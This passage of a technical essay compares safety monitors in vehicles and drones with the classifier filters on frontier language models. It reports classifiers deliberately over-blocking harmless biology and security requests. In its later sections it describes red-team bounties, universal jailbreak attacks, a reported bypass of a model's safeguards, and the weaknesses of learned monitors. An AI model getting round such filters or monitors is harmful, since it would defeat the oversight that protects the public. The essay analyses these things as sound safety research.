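Whether the robotaxi could have avoided the first impact is disputed. Exponent calculated that it had to start braking at least 0.78 seconds beforehand, which is when the pedestrian landed in its lane, and concluded that the collision may have been unavoidable. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, uses the same figure to argue that the car could physically have stopped. But it would have had to brake the instant the pedestrian landed, which left its software no time to react. Koopman's argument is stronger about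 the earlier warning signs. Almost two seconds before the Nissan hit the pedestrian, the robotaxi had predicted paths for both that were consistent with a collision, but its planning software checked only for conflicts with its own path.

### A manoeuvre chosen from bad information

What happened next is much less disputed. After a collision, Cruise's software chose between staying put and pulling over, depending partly on where the car had been hit. It inferred the point of impact from the positions of tracked objects just before contact. The pedestrian was lying too close to the car for the laser scanners to detect more than a raised leg, so the tracking data placed the pedestrian at the side of the car instead of in front. The software therefore recorded a side impact and chose to pull over to the outermost lane instead of making an emergency stop.

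The robotaxi was already in the outermost lane, but its map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software did not accept the position as a place to stop. According to Exponent, this contributed to the car moving, but the main cause was that the software had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact. Exponent found no evidence of a hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the crash. Koopman describes such a case as a functional insufficiency, which ISO 21448 covers.

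The regulators' documents agree on the main facts. California's Department of Motor Vehicles also put the distance at about 20 feet and the speed at 7 mph. Cruise told the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) in a defect filing that its software had mistaken the impact for a lateral collision and tried to pull over "rather than remaining stationary".

A simple monitor that compared wheel speeds limited the harm. The trapped pedestrian resisted the car's motion, which made one wheel turn differently from the others. The software treated the mismatch as a fault in the car and stopped the car. Without that check, the car might have continued for up to 100 feet. The software never recognised that somebody was underneath, even though a side camera showed the pedestrian's legs throughout. The monitor worked because it could detect an effect of the danger without identifying the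 cause.

### When a fallback is not safe

Cruise's pull-over was meant to bring the car to a "minimal risk condition", an industry term for a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. Koopman points out that, despite the name, this is not necessarily the condition with the lowest possible risk. Moving to the edge of the road is usually sensible because a car stopped in traffic may be hit or may block an ambulance, but it is one of the worst things a car can do when a person is underneath it.

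Cruise's pull-over, like the drone's braking, was safe only from certain states. The software needed a condition to identify those states, such as strong evidence that nobody was under or against the car. F3269's coverage rule would have required evidence at design time that the manoeuvre was safe in every state where the software might select it.

Two analyses could have exposed the problem. Engineers using the signal-by-signal method that Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues applied to a learned pilot would have asked when a command to drive on after a collision could cause harm, and one of the first answers is when a person is under the wheels. A dependent failure analysis would have shown that the choice of manoeuvre depended on the object tracking. The car was more likely to hit a pedestrian whom the tracking had lost, and the software then used the same tracking to decide how to respond, so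 the tracking data was least reliable when the recovery function depended on it.

Koopman argues that the car should at least have waited for a remote operator's permission before moving. The wait could have been short, because Cruise's remote staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, and one of them reported seeing the pedestrian flung onto the bonnet. But the car began to move again a twentieth of a second after stopping. Exponent likewise concluded that an attentive human driver would have known there had been an impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

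The day after the crash, Cruise's engineering and safety teams asked whether to ground the fleet until they had a fix. The chief executive, Kyle Vogt, and the chief operating officer, Gil West, decided that the data did not justify it, given the fleet's overall record. Vogt reportedly called the crash an extremely rare "edge case". The Nissan's part in it may have been that rare, but the design error would remain in every car with the same software until it was fixed, and any of those cars could respond in the same way to a person lying in the same place.

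The California DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October (*DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension*, 2023). Cruise paused its driverless fleet two days later, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report*, and recalled the software on 950 vehicles in November. Cruise said a car with the updated software would have stayed still in the same situation. NHTSA closed its investigation after Cruise stopped operating (*ODI Resume*, 2025).

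### How often such failures happen

The two accidents show that these failures can happen, but not how often. Cruise had reported over five million miles of driving by the time of the San Francisco crash. One dragging in five million miles gives a 95% confidence interval for the true rate of about one in 900,000 miles to one in 200 million. That range understates the uncertainty, because people studied this fleet closely only after the accident.

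Neither NHTSA's summary nor the NTSB's report gives the counts needed to compare the harm that a protective layer prevents with the harm it causes. NHTSA examined 1,113 reports of conflicts between Cruise vehicles and pedestrians, five of which ended in a collision, but its summary omits how often a car pulled over safely after an impact. The NTSB's report gives no figure for how often Uber's one-second delay prevented a needless emergency stop, or how often Volvo's braking would have interfered with Uber's system. To make the comparison, a maker would have to log every activation, including those that ended well, and review recordings for dangers that failed to activate the layer.

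## Experiments on whether a function and its monitor fail together

Experiments can supply the failure rates that accident reports lack, because researchers can run a function and its check many times on the same inputs and count how often both fail. The best-known early experiment used ordinary programs, not neural networks, to test whether separately written programs fail independently, as engineers widely assumed.

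### Twenty-seven programs and a million inputs

In N-version programming, several teams write the same program from one specification without consulting each other, and a voter takes the majority answer. Airbus already used a two-program form of the idea to control the slats and flaps of the A310 when Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested the assumption behind it. (This is the same Nancy Leveson who later criticised safety cases.)

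Students at the University of Virginia wrote nine programs, and students at the University of California, Irvine, wrote 18. Each program read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other, and each program had to pass 200 random test cases. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests.

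The programs were good. Six never failed, and the worst failed on 9,656 inputs, or just under 1%. But the failures overlapped:

| Programs failing on the same input | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of inputs | 551 | 343 | 242 | 73 | 32 | 12 | 2 |

In total, at least two programs failed on 1,255 inputs. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would have produced about 126 such inputs. The standard deviation of that count is about √126, or 11, so the observed count is about 100 standard deviations too high. Knight and Leveson's threshold for rejecting independence at the 99% level was 2.33 standard deviations.

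Some pairs failed together much more often than the total suggests. Program 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 inputs, and program 20, from Irvine, failed on every one of them. If their failures had been independent, about 0.3 joint failures would have been expected, since program 20 was right on 99.9% of all inputs. An engineer who tested program 20 alone and then used it to check program 8 would have had a checker that was wrong on every input where program 8 failed.

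About half of the 45 faults involved two or more programs, and these came from shared misunderstandings. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding. More than one programmer tested whether three points lay on a straight line by checking for an angle of zero, and forgot that 180 degrees also counts.

### The dispute that followed

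Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), a leading proponent of N-version programming, and several former students objected to the experiment. They called the programming process casual, the problem too small and the testing inadequate, and said that their own stricter experiments had given different results.

In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that none of the UCLA experiments had tested for independence. In one of them, the programs failed on an average of 27% of inputs, compared with 0.07% in Knight and Leveson's experiment, although the UCLA inputs may have been chosen for difficulty. They also argued that UCLA's stricter process left less room for programs to differ. The specification for the latest UCLA experiment was 64 pages long and prescribed algorithms, while theirs was six pages and stated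 only what the program had to do.

A replication answered the critics better. A group led by NASA, which included one of those critics, John Kelly, ran 20 programs from four universities on 921,000 inputs and also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently. The group reported the work in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*.

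The critics had a point about scale, since students' programs of a few hundred lines are weak evidence of the size of the effect in a large professional system. Knight and Leveson claimed only that independence had failed for their particular problem. They also found that redundancy helped. According to the figures in their reply, a vote among three programs failed on about 4 inputs in 100,000, some 17 times less often than a single program. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have failed on about 1 input in a million.

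The question has become practical again because language models make it easy to write extra versions of a program. *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have started to experiment with many versions built from one specification.

### Why separate teams fail on the same inputs

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained how programs could fail together even if their authors never met. Some inputs are harder than others. Let θ(x) be the probability that a randomly chosen version of the program fails on input x. The result then takes three steps:

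1. For one fixed input x, two separately written versions both fail with probability θ(x) × θ(x) = θ(x)².
2. Over all the inputs that occur in use, the probability that both fail is the average of this quantity, E[θ²].
3. The variance of θ is defined as Var θ = E[θ²] − (E θ)², so:

P(both fail) = (E θ)² + Var θ

The first term is the value expected if failures were independent. The second measures how much difficulty varies across inputs, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard.

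Suppose 1% of inputs have θ = 0.1 and the rest have θ = 0. Each version then fails on 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001 of inputs, or once in 1,000. Both fail on 0.01 × 0.1² = 0.0001 of inputs, or once in 10,000. If they failed independently, both would fail only once in a million, so the variance of θ accounts for 99% of the joint failures. When one version fails, the input must be one of the hard ones, so the other version's chance of failing rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10.

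Eckhardt and Lee had no measured values of θ, so they tried plausible ones. In one example, a single version fails on two in 10,000 inputs. If versions failed independently, a vote among five would fail less than once in a billion inputs. Under their model, reaching that rate takes 17 versions. If more than half of all versions fail on some inputs, adding versions can make the vote less reliable, because the wrong answer tends to win on those inputs.

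The formula gives an average over all the pairs that teams might write, and a particular pair can do better or worse. It also assumes that both versions come from the same kind of team doing the same job, whereas a monitor does a different job from the function it watches. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, give the version for two different kinds of program, A and B, from earlier work by Littlewood and Miller:

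P(both fail) = E θ_A × E θ_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance is positive if inputs that are hard for one tend to be hard for the other, and negative if they tend to be easy for the other. Suppose a learned planner fails only in the 1% of scenes with low sun, and its radar monitor only in the 1% with a stationary lorry, each one time in ten. If no scene has both, the two never fail together, which is less often than independence predicts. If a tenth of the low-sun scenes also contain a stationary lorry, both fail once in 100,000 scenes, ten times as often as independence predicts. An assessor needs to know how far the hard scenes overlap, and cannot work that out from the two separate failure rates.

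### A monitor simple enough to be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby offer the strongest defence of simple monitors, because their argument avoids the covariance. It grew out of work on the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England, where either of two systems can shut down the reactor. The primary system contains about 100,000 lines of code, and nobody thought they could plausibly claim it had no faults. The target for that system was at most one failure in 1,000 demands. The secondary system is hard-wired and does much less, so engineers might reasonably claim that its design has no faults.

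A "perfect" channel in this sense never fails, however many demands it receives. Let p_A be the probability that the main channel fails on a demand, and p_B the probability that the simple channel is imperfect. The proof runs as follows:

1. If the simple channel is perfect, the system cannot fail. A system failure therefore requires the main channel to fail *and* the simple channel to be imperfect.
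2. Assume the worst about an imperfect channel, namely that it fails every time the main channel does.
3. The simple channel is either perfect or not before any demand arrives. If p_A and p_B are known, a failure of the main channel on one demand gives no further information about which it is.
4. The two probabilities can therefore be multiplied: P(system fails) ≤ p_A × p_B.

Step 3 would not work for two ordinary programs, because when one fails, the input is probably hard and the other is more likely to fail too. It works here because a perfect channel has no hard inputs, and step 2 already assumes the worst about an imperfect one. The same argument applies to a monitor that watches a function continuously, with the function's failure rate per hour in place of p_A.

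The proof treats p_A and p_B as known, but an assessor has only beliefs about them, and these can be linked. If the main channel fails a test because its developers misread a requirement, an assessor may start to doubt the simple channel too. Littlewood and Rushby put such doubts into a third number, C, the probability of a fault common to both channels, and assume that such a fault always defeats both:

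P(system fails) ≤ C + p_A × p_B

They suggest 10⁻⁵ for C, 10⁻³ for p_A and 10⁻² for p_B, which gives a bound of 2 × 10⁻⁵, or one failure in 50,000 demands. If better engineering reduced both p_A and p_B to 10⁻⁴, their product would fall to 10⁻⁸, but the bound would only halve, because C would still be 10⁻⁵. British nuclear guidance also recommended 10⁻⁵ as the limit for any claim about common-cause faults.

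### Estimating the chance of imperfection

The hardest number to estimate is p_B, the probability that the monitor contains a fault. Littlewood and Rushby interpret it as the share of faulty monitors among all those a given development process might produce. Running the monitor cannot measure p_B, because a flawed monitor that has not yet failed looks exactly like a perfect one, but a single failure in testing would show that the monitor is flawed and invalidate the estimate. Littlewood and Rushby consider values between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 credible for a simple monitor with a formal proof, but admit that assessors have no experience of making such estimates.

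In a follow-up, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues relax the requirement to "quasi-perfection", a failure probability so small that it is practically zero. This claim is easier to believe, but somebody still has to justify the probability that it is true.

Proof tools can supply part of the evidence. Copilot is a language that NASA uses to write monitors for experimental drones and rovers, and its compiler turns each monitor into C code. In *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)*, Scott, Perez and colleagues (2025) built a tool that proves, for each monitor, that the C code behaves as the Copilot version does. While testing the tool, they found several bugs in Copilot itself, including unsafe use of memory and a function that returned 1 instead of 0 for an input of zero. Simple monitors written by careful people can evidently have faults, though a proof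 can remove faults of this kind.

Proving that a monitor's code meets its specification does not show that the monitor checks the right thing. Littlewood and Rushby describe American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300 that stalled repeatedly in May 1997. One of its monitors treated any roll faster than 40 degrees per second as implausible, and therefore as a sign of a faulty data connection. The aircraft really was rolling that fast, so the monitor, working as specified, triggered a reset that blanked the main instruments while the pilots were trying to recover.

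An Airbus A340 had the opposite problem in February 2005, when two engines stopped for lack of fuel although other tanks held plenty. A separate computer monitored the fuel levels, but the warning system did not use its warnings unless both main fuel computers had failed. One of the main computers could no longer send its commands, but the aircraft's logic still rated it the healthier of the two. The condition therefore made the monitor depend on the system it was supposed to check. Littlewood and Rushby suspect that the designers added it to avoid false alarms. If so, their reason was much the same as Uber's for delaying emergency braking.

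Littlewood and Rushby conclude that "perfection" does not apply to the choice of what to monitor. A measurable property, such as roll rate, may indicate a danger well in some situations and badly in others, so the assessor has to estimate how reliable it is. This limits their argument to hazards that a few measurements define almost exactly, such as the drone's fence. A monitor that has to recognise a lorry will sometimes be wrong, so its p_B is 1 and it does not lower the bound.

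Newer designs still depend on the same assumption. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) lets the safety layer use the output of some learned functions, but its guarantee assumes that the safety layer never produces a fault within its verified domain. It also requires those functions to be independent of the one the layer protects.

### Training that removes the errors a monitor can catch

An imperfect monitor's value depends on which errors the learned function makes, and training changes those errors. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli tested this in the CARLA driving simulator (*Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, 2022). Their learned controller was a single neural network that mapped sensor data directly to driving commands. The monitor was conventional code with its own laser scanner. It tracked objects ahead, estimated how fast the car was approaching them and braked hard if the gap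 became too short. By the usual criteria, the monitor was well separated from the controller.

The researchers saved the controller at five stages of training, C1 to C5, and ran each version on the same 2,400 trips, 600 in each of four traffic conditions. They first ran every trip without the monitor until the car crashed or arrived. They then replayed the recorded trip with the monitor on, but let it brake only in the last two seconds before the crash. Otherwise an early false alarm might have slowed the car and prevented the dangerous situation, and they could not have told whether the monitor would have handled it.

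C5 was the safest controller on its own, and C2 was generally the next best. With the monitor on, their order reversed:

| Traffic | Crashes per km without monitor, C2 → C5 | Share of crashes prevented, C2 → C5 | Crashes per km with monitor, C2 → C5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.50 → 0.29 | 76% → 57% | 0.120 → 0.125 |
| Twice the pedestrians | 0.48 → 0.32 | 73% → 54% | 0.130 → 0.147 |
| Twice the vehicles | 0.69 → 0.51 | 75% → 60% | 0.173 → 0.204 |
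| Twice as many of both | 0.74 → 0.55 | 74% → 60% | 0.192 → 0.220 |

In normal traffic, C2 would cause 50 crashes per 100 km, of which the monitor would prevent 38 and miss 12. C5 would cause only 29, of which the monitor would prevent between 16 and 17 and miss between 12 and 13. Training had removed about 21 crashes, but the monitor would have prevented those anyway. With twice as many vehicles, the monitor missed about three more crashes per 100 km with C5 than with C2.

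An assessor who had measured the monitor on C2 and assumed it would work equally well on C5 would have predicted 0.107 crashes per km, averaged over the four conditions. The actual rate was 0.174, so the prediction would have been 39% too low. Separate testing is attractive because a maker can measure the monitor once and multiply the result by each new controller's error rate, as this assessor did.

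Terrosi and colleagues present the result as proof that the effect can happen, not as an estimate of how common it is. Their car was very immature, crashing every few kilometres, and they followed only one course of training. The share of crashes prevented fell sharply in all four conditions, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The rise in the overall crash rate is less certain, because each condition had at most 600 crashes. With the monitor, C5 was still safer than C1 in every condition, so training did not make the car worse overall. The monitor always helped, but its false alarms could not cause crashes in this test.

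The researchers also ask whether training the controller on the monitor's alarms would strengthen the effect. It plausibly would, because the training would target exactly the errors the monitor can detect.

ASTM F3269 is meant to let makers upgrade a complex function with few changes to its approval, but the effect means that this depends on the monitor. A geofence monitor with a valid proof catches every attempt to cross the fence, even after the network is replaced. The laser-scanner monitor missed about a quarter of crashes at its best, and its makers would have to test it again after every update because a new network could change that share.

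### Monitors that look for unfamiliar inputs

Some monitors measure how far the current situation is from the training data and raise an alarm when it looks unfamiliar, rather than checking for a particular danger. Engineers call this out-of-distribution detection. It appeals to makers because learned functions often fail in unfamiliar situations, and because nobody has to list the dangers in advance. Most such detectors are learned or tuned on data, so they rarely have the proof that an assured monitor needs.

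Published scores can look excellent, but they can depend heavily on the test method. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared 15 detectors in six simulated environments. The best had an AUROC of 0.958, which means it would rate an abnormal case as more suspicious than a normal one about 96% of the time. The study's easier pilot test would have made the new method's benefit look about ten times larger than it was in the main test.

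An AUROC score also doesn't show how many dangers a detector catches at a tolerable false-alarm rate. *RAPT* (2026), a study of humanoid robots, therefore fixed the false-alarm rate at 0.5% of episodes and measured the share of abnormal episodes each detector caught. In simulation, its detector's share was 34 percentage points higher than the best rival's. Even a 0.5% rate may be too high for a vehicle. If one trip in 10,000 contains a real danger, a detector that catches every danger at that false-alarm rate still produces about 50 false alarms for each real one.

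Detectors score much lower at predicting that the function will fail than at recognizing that something is unusual. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) tested five out-of-distribution detectors on a robot controller that completed 40% of its tasks. Their balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged, ranged from 0.54 to 0.64 on familiar tasks and from 0.55 to 0.70 on new ones, where guessing would score 0.50 on either. Unfamiliarity is a poor predictor of failure because a robot can succeed in a strange situation and fail in an ordinary one.

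*Blind to What They Can Fix* (2026) reports the miss and false-alarm rates of one rule for monitoring self-improving software agents in the video game Seaquest. The rule compares how often the agents' own checks apply with how often they apply in a set of reference episodes. It missed 41% of 168 failures and raised alarms in 21% of episodes in which nothing had changed. If one episode in 1,000 contained a failure, 100,000 episodes would produce 59 correct detections, 41 misses and about 21,000 false alarms.

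Without that rule, the agents' checks missed about half of the failures. For 16 changes to the game that the checks were particularly bad at detecting, they missed 59%. Adding a few relevant measurements cut that to 5%, while adding the same number of unrelated ones left it at 58%. More monitoring therefore helps only if it covers what the existing checks leave out.

### What an assessor can ask for

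An assessor who reads that a monitor is "independent" can ask for a record of how often it caught the function's errors. Program 20 would have caught none of program 8's errors, despite being right on 99.9% of all inputs. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) uses a similar measure called "safety gain", which scores a perception system and its monitor together and penalises errors that the monitor misses. The paper also tracks how much the monitor interferes with the vehicle's work.

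The maker should break this record down by condition, because Eckhardt and Lee's result implies that joint failures are concentrated in hard scenes. The assessor also needs to know how often each condition occurs on the road. *CUBICS* (2026) notes that run-time monitors usually report only whether a limit has been broken, not a failure probability that accounts for such conditions.

After each retraining, the maker has to repeat the test with errors made by the new function, because it may no longer make the errors collected from earlier versions. If retraining cuts the error rate tenfold, the maker needs ten times as much driving or simulation to collect the same number of errors.

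The assessor can ask how often a detector of unfamiliar inputs detects kinds of abnormality that its developers did not see, with its false-alarm rate set at a level users would accept. The test should include failures in ordinary scenes.

A maker who claims that a monitor is perfect should provide a proof of its code, separate evidence that the property it checks corresponds to the danger, and an estimate of the remaining chance of a fault shared by the monitor and the function. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) suggests a useful specification for each condition that a monitor watches. It would state the assumption behind the check, the signal and how often it updates, the threshold, the required response and its deadline, and who must resolve the problem.

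The assessor can then limit the monitor's credit to what the evidence supports. Suppose the inspection drone's makers have collected 300 unsafe commands from its network, and the monitor and autopilot handled all of them. With 95% confidence, they fail on fewer than about 1 in 100 such commands. If the network issues one unsafe command every 1,000 hours, the makers can claim one accident in 100,000 hours. Assuming independence would have let them claim one in ten million hours.

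Testing cannot support the much lower failure rates that airliners require. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that no experiment can justify assuming independence at that level, and that subjective arguments are too weak to replace an experiment. An airliner's maker therefore needs a monitor simple enough to prove correct. Without one, the learned function needs its own evidence for approval.

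## Filters on frontier AI models compared with assured monitors

On 9 November 2026 the American AI company Anthropic released one language model under two names. Claude Fable 5.2 is open to all users and has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Claude Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model, but organisations must apply for access (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). According to Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the only difference between the two is that Mythos has more permissive safeguards.

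Anthropic restricts the model in one form and sells it to everybody in the other, so the argument for the wide release must depend on the system around the model. The argument for using run-time assurance on the inspection drone is of the same kind, since nobody has verified the drone's network. The two cases are similar enough to compare part by part, though the comparison fails in several places.

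### What surrounds the model

Anthropic described most of these safeguards when it released two earlier versions, Fable 5 in June and Fable 5.1 in September. The main safeguards are classifiers, which Anthropic says are separate AI systems that detect potential misuse and stop the main model from responding. When a classifier flags a request to Fable, a less capable model answers instead, and the user is told. In tests of Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 4.8 took over most of the flagged cybersecurity tasks, and Claude Opus 5 took over the biology tasks.

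For cybersecurity, Anthropic trains the classifiers to distinguish four categories of use. At the release of Fable 5 they were as follows:

| Category | Example | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Writing ransomware | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Testing a network by breaking into it | Block, until Anthropic can better limit access to trusted people |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other tools already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a precaution |
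| Benign | Debugging | Allow |

The precaution in the third row is a "safety margin". Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the classifiers deliberately block some requests that are probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones get through. Anthropic made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. It also relies on training the model to refuse, access controls, and analysing patterns of misuse afterwards.

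The margin inconvenienced many users. Classifiers intervened in less than 5% of Fable 5 sessions at launch, but they blocked nearly all questions about biology. Anthropic then rewrote the biology classifier's "constitution", the set of rules that separates permitted from restricted content, and retrained the classifier on new examples. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports about 85% fewer biology interventions in testing. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session in its coding product. Part of that reduction came from loosening the rules, because Fable 5.1 is allowed to look for software vulnerabilities and Fable 5 was more restricted. A lower intervention rate therefore doesn't by itself show that a classifier has improved.

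In June, three days after the launch, the US government applied export controls to both models because Amazon researchers had reported a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. It tested the technique and found that it unlocked no capability that weaker models lacked. Anthropic still trained a new classifier, which blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also flags ordinary coding requests more often. The government lifted the controls on 30 June.

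### How well the filters work

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) set out the basic design. One classifier checked the user's prompt and another checked the model's output as it appeared. Anthropic's researchers trained both on artificial examples generated from a constitution. The system refused 0.38% of ordinary production traffic and added 23% to the computation needed to run the model.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, report a cheaper successor, which covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It works as follows:

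1. A "probe" reads the guarded model's internal activations, the numbers that the model computes anyway while it writes. The probe is a simple weighted sum, so running it costs almost nothing.
2. If the probe's score is high, as it was for about 5.5% of traffic, a second classifier reads the whole exchange. This one is a small language model, fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5.
3. The system combines the two scores, with a weight of 0.55 on the probe and 0.45 on the classifier, and refuses if the result is too high.

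The researchers paid outsiders to attack this system and three others. They recorded a "high-risk vulnerability" when a single attack drew detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions.

| System | Computing cost, relative to the first row | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and output classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
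| One classifier that reads prompt and output together | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The saving in compute is the clearest result. The new filter uses 3.5% as much compute as the older one, so if the older filter added 23% to the model's compute, as the 2025 original did, the new one adds about 0.8%. The fall in refusals is smaller than it looks, because the rebuilt version of the old design refused 0.073% of traffic, not 0.38%. Two of the alternatives also refused less than the final system.

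The evidence for better protection is weaker. At the old design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced between three and four vulnerabilities, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The single vulnerability found gives a 95% confidence interval for the rate of about one in 36,000 attempts to one in 8 million. No participant found a "universal" attack, one that got the model to answer all eight questions in at least half the detail of an unguarded model. But experts outside the bounty programme found universal attacks on the third system, with substantial effort and automated tools.

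Cunningham and colleagues also ran their filters on about 7,000 recorded exchanges from earlier attacks. A probe alone let about 1.4% of the attacks succeed, and combining it with the small classifier let fewer succeed. Unlike a recorded attack, a real attacker can adapt to the filter and try again. If each attempt had an independent 1.4% chance of success, someone who made 100 attempts would succeed at least once about 76% of the time.

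None of these figures measures Fable. The researchers tested the final system on an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and only for weapons-related questions. Fable's classifiers cover more subjects with a much larger margin, so their refusal rate may be quite different. Anthropic reports that outside testers spent over 1,000 hours on Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards without finding a universal attack, although the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short initial test.

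### The parts of F3269 in a chat system

Set against ASTM F3269, the system looks like this:

| Part of F3269 | Counterpart in Fable | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Complex function | The language model | Good |
| Input manager | None that supplies assured data | Poor |
| Monitor | Learned classifiers | Poor |
| Switch | Software that routes the request | Good |
| Recovery function | A refusal, or a weaker model | Good for a refusal in a chat; otherwise partial |
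| Predefined bounds | Categories of permitted use | Poor |
| Trigger threshold | The edge of the safety margin | Partial |
| Coverage | The subjects that the classifiers can recognise | Poor |

The model is a complex function as F3269 defines the term, because it lacks accepted assurance evidence. The switch also fits the standard, because a few lines of conventional code can send a request to one model or another.

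The monitor is the part of a frontier AI system that fits these standards least. F3269 requires an assured monitor, and EASA's present limits rule out a learned one in the strictest role. Anthropic builds its classifier from a language model because judging whether a question about a virus is dangerous requires some understanding of biology. Cofer's doubt about monitors that are no simpler than the learned function therefore applies in full. Littlewood and Rushby's argument for possibly perfect monitors can't support these classifiers either, since Anthropic says they make mistakes.

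Attackers can also influence the data that a classifier checks. The drone's fence monitor gets the drone's position from instruments that the neural network cannot influence, but a classifier reads a prompt that the attacker wrote and the answer it produced. An input manager could not fix this, because no range check or comparison with an accelerometer can establish whether a user who claims to work in a hospital is telling the truth.

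That matters because harm here often depends on facts outside the conversation. Anthropic observes that authorised security testers and criminals do many of the same things, and differ in who they are and whose permission they have. Vetting organisations before they get access to Mythos deals with part of this problem. In F3269's terms, the vetting works more like a restriction on where the aircraft may fly than like a monitor.

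The bounds for a frontier model's filters also move as other tools improve, whereas a drone's fence stays the same when a competitor releases a better drone. Anthropic's draft scale for the severity of attacks on its filters measures how far an attack takes somebody beyond the tools already available. Its appendix gives the example of a hypothetical model that could be made to find Log4Shell, a notorious software flaw. In December 2021, before other tools could find the flaw, the attack would have been serious. Today every scanner detects it, so the same behaviour scores zero.

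The safety margin serves the same purpose as F3269's recovery region. The drone's designers could calculate where that region starts, but nobody has an equation that relates a classifier's score to the harm an answer could do. If a drone one metre from the fence measures its distance as 100 metres, an instrument is faulty, but a classifier can give a harmful request a low score even when every part of the system works as designed.

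Filters and assured monitors are more alike in how they handle delay. The classifiers examine an answer while the model is still writing it, and they cannot take back text that has already reached the user. In training, the probe averages its scores over 16 tokens (words or pieces of words), so that one odd token does not trigger a refusal. Like a late trigger on an aircraft, averaging avoids needless interventions but makes the monitor slower to react.

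Coverage is the hardest part to calculate. The drone's designers could tabulate it by height and wind, but there is no comparable list of possible conversations. Anthropic can name the subjects its classifiers address, and it tests the classifiers on samples, but those tests cannot establish that the filter works for every conversation outside the sample.

### When stopping is not safe

A refusal is an excellent recovery function for a chat because it is far simpler than the model, is always available, and leaves the user no closer to a weapon.

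Falling back to a weaker model is more useful but harder to classify. Opus is a learned function without assurance evidence, so F3269 would not accept it. Anthropic argues that Opus, however it behaves, cannot give a malicious user as much help as the stronger model could. This is like replacing the drone with one whose battery is too small to reach the fence. The argument can be sound, but it depends on measuring what the weaker model can do, and those measurements need repeating as people find better ways to use it. Anthropic also filters Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, sending higher-risk requests to an even less capable model or blocking them, so the chain of fallbacks ends in a refusal.

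Stopping an agent, which carries out tasks by operating software, can be unsafe in the way that stopping a car on a motorway is. If a classifier stopped an agent halfway through moving a company's customer records to a new database, some records would be in the old system, some in the new one and perhaps a few in neither. Anthropic's published scores show a mild version of this problem. In OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, Fable 5.1 scored zero on every task in which its safeguards intervened. Those scores record unfinished tasks rather than damage, but leaving a task unfinished can itself be harmful in a real company.

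A weaker model may be able to finish the task, as Opus did in some of Anthropic's other tests. Otherwise the designer needs a recovery function specific to the task, such as restoring the old database from a copy. Cruise's pull-over manoeuvre shows the risk of using one recovery function for every situation.

### Failures that people look for

The accident-rate calculation for the drone multiplies two probabilities, which makes sense when unsafe commands occur independently of the monitor's weaknesses. An attacker, however, deliberately chooses inputs that exploit those weaknesses. Finding one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts therefore does not mean that one dangerous request in 198,000 will succeed. Almost no dangerous requests succeed until someone finds the vulnerability, but that person can then use it repeatedly and tell others about it until Anthropic fixes it.

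The useful measures are how long a gap takes to find, how much it gives the attacker, and how quickly the company notices and repairs it. The vulnerability in the final system took 30 hours to find, which is less than a working week for one skilled person. Some attacks also make the model less capable. Two that the researchers tried on Claude Opus 4 cut its score on a graduate-level science test from 74% to 49% in one case and 32% in the other. The researchers were worried by the spread between those scores because a future attack might reduce the model's abilities less.

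Anthropic accepts that it probably cannot prevent all universal attacks, so it aims to make them slow and expensive enough that it can detect them before anyone uses them widely. This is a reasonable security strategy, but it gives up the main guarantee of run-time assurance, that the monitor keeps the system safe whatever the complex function does. It depends instead on people watching for misuse and retraining the filter, and some harm could occur before they do.

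### Whether language models make the same mistakes

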